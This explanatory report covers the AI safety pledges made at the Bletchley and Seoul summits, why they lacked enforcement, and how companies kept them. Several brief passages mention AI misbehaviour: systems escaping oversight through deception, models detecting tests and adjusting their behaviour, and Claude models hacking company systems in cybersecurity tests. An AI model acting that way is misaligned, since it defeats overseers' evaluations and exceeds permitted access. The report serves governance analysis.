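# AI safety summit pledges and how they could become enforceable rules

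## What did governments and companies promise at Bletchley and Seoul?

At the international AI summits, governments and the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence discuss the technology's dangers and benefits and make public promises about it. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and ran the second with South Korea in May 2024. France and India have hosted since. Companies' promises at the first two summits included letting governments test new models, publishing safety policies, and holding back any model too dangerous to release. No court or regulator can enforce these promises. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would have to be "put on a legal or regulatory footing in due course".

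### Terms

Most of the promises concern frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems, built for one kind of task, that could do comparable harm. The companies at Seoul kept the general-purpose part of the definition but dropped the narrow systems. Both definitions compare models with the most advanced ones available, so an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI when competitors release better ones.

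A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried out such a policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company says it must add safeguards or stop. In the version METR examined, the policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic required itself to strengthen its protections once a model crossed that threshold. OpenAI's policy had two levels. OpenAI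 could not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards had reduced the risk enough. A model at the "Critical" level also needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom launched the first one, the AI Safety Institute, at Bletchley and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

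A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce, while a binding rule is a duty set by law or treaty, with a body able to act on a breach. The same duty can take either form. At Seoul, companies undertook to publish safety frameworks "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". A company that ignores that promise may face embarrassment but breaks no law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, creates a legal duty for large developers, each of which "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

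### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, including ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society representatives. The summit and the preparations for it produced four outcomes, each backed by different groups.

The widest agreement was the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, signed by 28 countries and the European Union. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments wrote that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They feared that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that developers might lose control of one that did not behave as humans intended. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation. They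 thought the risks were hard to predict partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

The Declaration is much less specific about action. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies across our countries", while recognising that approaches might differ with national circumstances. Each country was to write its own policy, and none promised any particular law. The governments assigned developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited harmful capabilities. The only date in the text is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again. The United States and China did agree, on paper, that frontier AI carries catastrophic risk and that the problem calls for international cooperation.

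The companies had moved a few days earlier. Before the summit the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas, which it listed in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023):

- managing risk as models grow more capable
- testing models, including by "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weak points
- reporting information about models to governments and users
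- security, above all for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and all that a thief needs to copy it
- channels through which outsiders can report flaws
- ways to mark AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- monitoring for misuse
- control of the data used in training

The policies appeared on 27 October 2023, when the government named six publishers in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Its later list adds a seventh, the smaller American developer Inflection. Each company had been asked to describe its own practice under common headings. The requests made at Seoul grew out of the first heading, "responsible capability scaling". Participants at Bletchley then pressed all frontier developers to write and publish such policies.

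On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, records what the session agreed. It covers Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, but not China. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants acknowledged that models needed testing for harmful capabilities before and after release. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluated models developed in their countries, and planned to share results with other countries where the models would be used, if they could do so safely.

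Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, presented the safety testing plan agreed at Bletchley as the end of self-assessment. Until then, he said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), only the companies had tested their own models, and "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". But the statement setting out the plan does not commit any company to hand over an unreleased model. The firmer wording is in the chair's summary of the whole summit, which says that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that the British government welcomed company commitments to allow testing by outsiders before public release. Anyone who wants to hold a company to the promise therefore has to rely on the host's account of what the company agreed, and on the vague word "appropriate".

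The fourth product was a scientific report. The countries at Bletchley, again including China, backed a review of research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The government deliberately limited the report to summarising existing research, without new results or policy or regulatory recommendations, as it explained in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). An advisory panel from the participating countries would assist. An interim version came out in time for Seoul, and the full International AI Safety Report was due before the French summit. This was the easiest of the four promises to keep, since governments only had to fund and read a report.

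Participants also raised tougher ideas but put them off to later meetings. One was that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Another was for governments to test models early in training. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said, "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability."

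### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was originally meant to be a small virtual meeting between two larger ones. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. The agenda was broader than that of the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley, with governments treating safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals.

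Governments agreed three texts, all included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley also agreed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. It mostly gives general support for cooperation and compatible national rules. Its signatories recognised the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers and wrote that they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", the companies' new promises. In diplomatic usage, to note something is to acknowledge that it exists without taking on any duty to uphold it.

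In a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety, annexed to the Declaration, the leaders announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", chiefly the new safety institutes. They wrote that the next steps "may" include sharing information about models, exchanging or jointly building tests, and monitoring incidents in which AI caused harm. The network was formed later in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026), the British institute. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government, now the network's coordinator, announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and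 evaluations driven forward*.

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, which had a wider membership and more substance. The ministers described two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks. One was meaningfully helping non-state groups develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a system's ability or tendency to escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. These descriptions were more specific than those at Bletchley, where governments had spoken of "domains" of concern.

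The ministers then planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to "identify thresholds" at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit. The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), describes this more strongly, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Both descriptions are defensible, but the ministers had promised only to work on proposals, not to adopt any.

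China had backed the Bletchley Declaration, but it is not on the list of signatories to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Its officials, academics and companies took part in person at Seoul, and the British government said it looked forward to "continued engagement with China". Brazil and Ireland, which had also backed the declaration, are missing from the list too, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China's absence meant that one of the two leading AI powers had not signed the only government text with a concrete task about severe risk.

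### The eight Seoul commitments

The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific promise made at either summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in full. The companies promised to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to show how they had done so by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the French summit in February 2025. They could change their approach as the science developed if they explained the change publicly.

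A paragraph of good practice precedes the numbered commitments. It largely repeats the nine areas from Bletchley, including red teaming, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and labels for AI-generated sound and images. The eight commitments are grouped under three headings. The first five cover risk management, the sixth covers accountability inside the company, and the last two cover external transparency.

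1. The company will assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. Results from independent evaluators and governments should count too, again as appropriate.
2. It will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It will check whether a model has crossed one, and how close it is to doing so. The company should take advice from trusted parties such as its home government, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give concrete examples of an intolerable situation.
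3. It will explain how it will choose and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds. Examples are changing how a model behaves and protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. It will set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It will carry on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it will, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all.
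5. It will keep investing in its ability to do all of the above, and will contribute to and take account of emerging best practice and international standards.
6. It will hold itself to the first five commitments through internal rules, which it will keep under review, and will assign people and resources to the job.
7. It will tell the public how it is carrying out the first six, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still give trusted parties, including its home government, the more detailed information that it withholds from the public.
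8. It will explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models' risks, the quality of its framework and whether it keeps to it.

The fourth commitment drew the most attention. For example, a company might declare that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be intolerable without safeguards, then find in testing that its new model can do this. The company would add protections, perhaps training the model to refuse such requests and tightening security around its weights, and estimate the remaining risk. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the company can release the model. If not, it withholds the model, and if no protection would ever be enough, it abandons the model. The promise covers development as well as release, which makes it stronger than a promise not to sell a dangerous product.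 But every step depends on the company's own judgement, since the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and estimates the remaining risk.

Some commitments are worded more strongly than others. Companies "will" set thresholds, but the thresholds "should" align with international agreements that bind their home governments. In May 2024 there was no such agreement on AI risk thresholds, and the ministers' plan was a first attempt at one. If both efforts had run to schedule, company thresholds and government proposals would both have been ready for the French summit. The eighth commitment requires the least, because a company that lets no outsider examine its models can satisfy it by saying so.

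The definitions at the end of the text let companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use a model. The definitions set one real standard, that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but do not specify who should make that assessment.

Most of the supporters quoted in the British government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) praised the commitments as a start. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe, and added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, hoped it would lay the ground for domestic regulation. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term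 AI in China, argued that thresholds had to be interoperable, so that each company's precautions would also protect others. The eight commitments do not require companies to use the same thresholds or to measure them in the same way.

### Who signed

Sixteen companies accepted the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The Ministerial Statement had no Chinese signatory.

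Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that day that they were the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian coding company Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The twenty signatories do not include DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had just sent NVIDIA's share price down. Signatories were due to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which opened three days after the four joined. Several of the original sixteen missed that deadline despite having almost nine months to meet it.

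### Dates of the summits

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom.
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, with South Korea and the United Kingdom as joint hosts.
- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris. The dates are in the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025).
- 16–21 February 2026: India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, on the dates in NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a page from an Indian government agency. The number of countries and international organisations endorsing its declaration was 88, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).
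- 21–22 June 2027: Geneva AI Summit, the fifth in the series, which Switzerland announced in its Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).
- 2028: the United Arab Emirates will host, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

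## Why did the pledges have no benchmarks and no enforcement?

Several signatories missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, and nobody had agreed what would happen if they did. The four-part test shows how far anyone can hold a company or a government to a pledge. It consists of four questions:

1. What counts as keeping the pledge?
2. What evidence shows this?
3. Who judges?
4. What follows a breach?

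American rules for medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads X-rays, answer all four. A manufacturer must show that its device is safe and effective, with evidence that any qualified person could review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence and can recall the device or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares this system with five other ways of governing AI, including the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. Rost asked whether outsiders can see what the organisation being overseen does, whether a competent body can make it justify itself, and whether that body can impose consequences. Rost rated the FDA's system "strong" on accountability and the companies' commitments "failing", because they met none of the three conditions. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's ratings, but a close reading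 of the Seoul text makes the "failing" rating hard to dispute.

### What the Seoul wording allows

Each company decides for itself what most of the commitments require, and chooses its own thresholds with no minimum. One company might set its threshold at a model that gives a novice some help with a biological weapon, and another at a model that could design such a weapon unaided, and both would have kept the promise to set a threshold. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked which companies already met the eight commitments. It left two unevaluated, on investing in safety methods and on internal accountability, as "too meta to evaluate". Checking the commitments paragraph by paragraph would also miss where a company's thresholds lie and whether its safeguards are good enough, which the commentator thought crucial but hard to write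 into a commitment.

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the text that AGORA reproduces. It qualifies the duty to assess risks before and during training, the use of results from outside evaluators, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments. The last three are points where an outsider could influence a company's decision. No one else is assigned to decide what is appropriate, so the company decides. The final commitment is even looser, since companies need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part.

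Companies also kept the right to change their approaches to all eight commitments, which "may evolve in the future", provided they announce the changes and give reasons. A company whose new model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish an explanation and release the model without breaking its pledge. The flexibility is defensible, since the science was moving fast and a threshold written in 2024 might make little sense two years later.

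Outsiders have little evidence to go on. At the time, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* identified the exception for risky or commercially sensitive information as a limit on the promise of openness. Each company decides what falls under the exception, and nobody can check its decisions without seeing what it has held back.

Nobody has the job of judging compliance, either. A company "should" pass the withheld details to its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. But no government undertook to read these reports, rule on whether a company had kept its promises, or act if it had not. Britain announced the commitments together with South Korea, but none of the sixteen original signatories had its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind works from London, but its parent company is American.

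The publication deadline does much better on the test, because anyone could check whether a company had a framework on its website by the opening of the French summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish one. But the companies had agreed no penalty for lateness, and a few vague pages would have met the deadline.

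Even if a parliament had copied the eight commitments into law word for word, a court would have struggled to find a breach, because a company could have answered most complaints by pointing to its own judgement of what was appropriate. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, considered the content of the commitments "broadly good" and thought the main problem was that they were not binding, but this understates the weakness of the wording.

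### Making the promise to halt enforceable

The most dramatic promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. Suppose a company's threshold is a model that gives novices serious help in making a biological weapon, and its newest model, still in training, is doing well on virology tests.

The rule needs a way to measure "serious help." One way would be a trial in which volunteers with basic scientific training attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, half with the model and half with only the internet. The rule would set in advance how large a gap in success rates counts as crossing the threshold.

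An enforceable rule would also have to deal with unclear test results, which are common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that the models had crossed a threshold. Under the Seoul wording, a company in that position can carry on if it judges the remaining risk to be low enough. An enforceable rule would treat a model as over the threshold until its developer had shown otherwise, much like the presumption of danger that participants discussed at Bletchley. This would be a burden on developers, because each of them would have had to convince somebody else that its safeguards were good enough before going ahead.

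"Develop" needs defining too. A company must test during training to stop development in time, but the first commitment asks for such tests only "as appropriate". The strongest promise in the text therefore depends on tests that a company may skip. A rule would set fixed points for testing and specify that stopping covers further training, release, and any use inside the company except safety work. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* noted that the companies had promised nothing specific about internal use, although much of the risk might come from developers using their own models to build the next ones.

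Test results from the company alone would not be enough evidence. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government acknowledged that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies and that outsiders were "unable to verify" the results. The regulator's own testers would need access to the training records and to the model, including a version without its safeguards. Even then, as Rost points out, tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Recent models can also often detect a test and adjust their behaviour. These limits are another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

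The British institute could test models, but the government set it up as "not a regulator", with no responsibility for release decisions and no power to certify a model as safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends against turning the safety institute into a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. These positions are compatible if the institute tests models and a separate regulator makes the decisions about them.

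Finally, the regulator would need the power to order a stop, and would have to use it before release, because a company cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Fines would have to be large enough to outweigh the profit from going ahead.

With all four parts, the promise might read roughly like this. A developer must test each frontier model at fixed points in training and give the regulator's testers full access. If the developer cannot show that the model is below the legal threshold for help with biological weapons, it must stop training, using and releasing the model until the regulator accepts its safeguards. The regulator may order an immediate stop and fine a developer that disobeys.

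British MPs identified similar gaps in their own country's rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, lists ten, including the definition of acceptable risk, statutory powers of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop.

### Why the hosts settled for promises

Six days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak gave the best-known reason when he asked, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), how governments could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". But he had already called his refusal to rush into regulation "a point of principle", based on a presumption in favour of innovation, so better science might not have changed his mind.

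Methods for measuring risk were immature. The paper that set up UK AISI found no common standard of quality or consistency in developers' safety research, and the institute has described model evaluation as "a new and rapidly evolving science". Ministers at Seoul had hoped to prepare proposals on shared risk thresholds for the French summit. Almost a year after that summit, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative set.

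The lack of agreed risk measures explains why the pledges contain no numbers, but not why nobody judges whether companies keep them. Governments do not need an agreed measure of biological risk to require a company to report its test results or follow its published framework. European legislators had also shown that they could use a rough measure. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, singles out models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as potentially posing systemic risk. In reactions collected by the University of Oxford (2023) after Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected Sunak's argument that AI was too poorly understood for law.

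Britain also had little power over the companies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that the country lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's ability to shape markets, and China's economic weight. A government can still set conditions for products sold on its territory, wherever the seller has its headquarters, but it risks companies taking their investment elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why the Labour government elected in July 2024, which had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, did not introduce a bill in its first parliamentary session. Peter Kyle had called for binding requirements while in opposition, but as technology secretary he spoke of needing "statecraft" and humility towards companies that spent more on innovation than the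 British state.

Those companies also controlled access to their unreleased models, which the government wanted. Sunak boasted that they had "trusted the UK with privileged access". They had given that access voluntarily and could withdraw it, so threatening them with penalties might have left the government knowing less about their models.

China posed a similar problem. Ritchie and colleagues describe opposition within Sunak's own party to inviting Beijing, and his team's view that an agreement without China would mean much less. A text with inspections and penalties would have been far harder for both Washington and Beijing to sign. The evidence that the text was kept soft to win their signatures is circumstantial. Sunak's remarks explain why China was invited, but they do not show that anyone removed an enforcement clause to secure a signature. The soft wording also did not keep China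 as a signatory, since it declined to sign the governments' texts at Seoul.

The timetable alone almost ruled out binding rules. Sunak announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it in November, and the Seoul meeting followed six months later. The summits had no standing institution behind them, and even the EU, which already had a parliament and a commission to write and pass laws, took four years to get from its 2020 white paper on AI to passing the AI Act.

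Commercial rivalry gave the companies their own reasons to prefer soft wording. Sunak said in his speech that developers had incentives to build the best models as quickly as possible. A company that stops work alone falls behind its competitors, and Rost argues that when one developer lowers its standards, the market pushes the others to follow. The exception for commercial secrets reflects the same pressure. Yet rivalry is also among the better arguments for a binding rule, because a company loses much less by stopping if its competitors have to stop too. At Seoul each company promised to halt regardless of what its rivals did, which makes the promise more demanding as written but harder to keep.

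### Are voluntary pledges worth having?

Defenders of the pledges argue that they are quick, set norms and serve as a draft for law. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to speed up shared standards, help the public judge individual companies and inform policy, according to the UK government's announcement. The White House made a similar argument in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calling an earlier set of promises "an important bridge to government action". Pledges can also cover companies in different countries more easily than laws can. No legislature in 2024 could have bound companies from the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates to the same text.

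The claim about speed holds up, but the record on norms is mixed. Ritchie and colleagues name three companies whose existing frameworks inspired the Seoul commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By a later count, eight of the twenty signatories had no framework, so twelve had published one. Some of those beyond the original three might have done so without the commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the 2023 White House promises in more detail. It breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. A low score may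 reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a broken promise, since most of the promises did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company might reasonably keep its security measures private. Two researchers rated each company independently and agreed on only 363 of 480 scores, and they traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the promises.

Wang and colleagues see advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different approaches without writing everything to minimise legal risk. They also warn that a public promise can give the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. It is unknown whether pledges speed up legislation or take pressure off lawmakers, and the researchers found little evidence so far on whether voluntary or mandatory policies work better. Some of the faults could be fixed without a law. The researchers recommend that companies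 and governments agree on a specific goal, state what evidence would show that a company had met it, and require a public report six months later. That would address the first two questions of the four-part test and let the public do some of the judging, but the only penalty for a breach would still be embarrassment.

Yoshua Bengio called the commitments "an important step forward" towards international governance of AI, but said on the day of the announcement in May 2024 that regulation would have to follow. Computer Weekly then asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

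Some legislators abroad have since turned the pledged duty to publish and follow a safety framework into a legal one, but Britain has not yet done so. In February 2024 its government predicted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models. Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public enough. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Narayan said that the institute had access before release to almost every frontier model from Western companies, all of it still under voluntary agreements.

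## Did the companies do what they promised?

The companies kept some of their promises. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. Openness about safety tests varied much more. In one case, the public took five months to learn that Google had given the British safety institute a leading model only after releasing it. No official body judged compliance, so outsiders relied on watchdog groups, academics and journalists, who could mostly see only what companies chose to publish.

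### Publishing a safety framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the policies of the first sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, repeated the result as six firms that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

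The "fully met" grade is generous to those six companies, because the Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could pass by addressing every item on the list, even if it didn't address them well. The grades are also one campaigning group's opinion, and some of the documents it graded were a few days old.

METR applied a simpler test in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of which signatories have published a framework for severe risks. METR does not grade the frameworks and warns that listing one is not an endorsement. Earlier in 2025, the list had eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. NVIDIA's brought the total to twelve by December.

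| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI, without a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

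Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on METR's earlier list, which matches the six full and four partial passes in the tracker. The six companies with an F were therefore probably those that had published no framework for severe risks, including IBM and Samsung. Of the companies without a framework in early 2025, only NVIDIA had published one by the end of the year.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined three days before the deadline, so little can be inferred from their missing it, but they had still published nothing ten months later. Mistral, the only French signatory, also missed the deadline, which was tied to the Paris summit.

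The companies also promised specific content in their frameworks, and some frameworks lack it. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none, although the fourth Seoul commitment covers development as well as release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers and concluded that even where a framework has the right sections, its wording can be too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept its word.

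The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, assessed nine companies using public documents and a survey. Of the seven that had signed at Seoul, five had published a framework and two, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had not. The index does not cover MiniMax, so this report relies on METR's December 2025 list for that company.

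For companies with frameworks, the index also records whether they had put them into practice. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. This is more useful to know than whether a document exists, but the evidence is weaker, because Anthropic's rating rests on its own survey answer and xAI did not return the survey.

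Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a good reason to treat the index's letter grades with care. These views matter much less for the finding that Mistral and Z.ai have no published frameworks, since either company could disprove it by pointing to a web page.

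In its defence, Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that businesses using these models can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone was also a risk. Mistral has a fair point about who should control a model after release, but this does not explain its missing framework, because the Seoul commitments make no exception for open-weight models. A developer that cannot recall its weights arguably has more reason to decide in advance which models it would never release.

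Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it, although it promised at Seoul to publish one. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to write safety and security frameworks, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains.

Z.ai's record is mixed. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, safe and under control, but preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. A year later, it still had no framework for its model GLM-5.2 and did not answer a journalist's questions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Yet Z.ai then delayed releasing the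 weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws and the company wanted to test its safety first, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported in August 2026. A safety framework is supposed to make a company do roughly this. But Z.ai has published no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what level of hacking ability led to the delay or whether the next model would be delayed too.

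Chinese developers also work under domestic rules and promises that the Seoul counts leave out. China requires providers of public AI services that could influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made separate safety commitments, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul. The Chinese rules mainly target unlawful content and security rather than catastrophic risks, so they do not replace the missing frameworks. But because of these rules, a Chinese company's absence from METR's list is poor evidence that it tests nothing.

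### The White House commitments of 2023

The counts of frameworks test one promise. The most detailed study of a whole set of promises concerns an earlier package, which the Biden White House obtained from AI companies before the summits began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted it in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments:

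1. to attack their own models in tests, using both staff and outsiders, before release
2. to share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. to protect unreleased model weights
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images
6. to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
7. to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
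8. to use AI on major problems such as disease and climate change

The companies meant to keep these promises until regulation covered the same ground. The White House set up no way of monitoring them.

Wang and colleagues based these companies' scores on their 30 indicators, which ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, only on material that the companies had deliberately published. This included policies, research papers, blog posts and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests. The researchers searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored one point on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents fell short or there were none.

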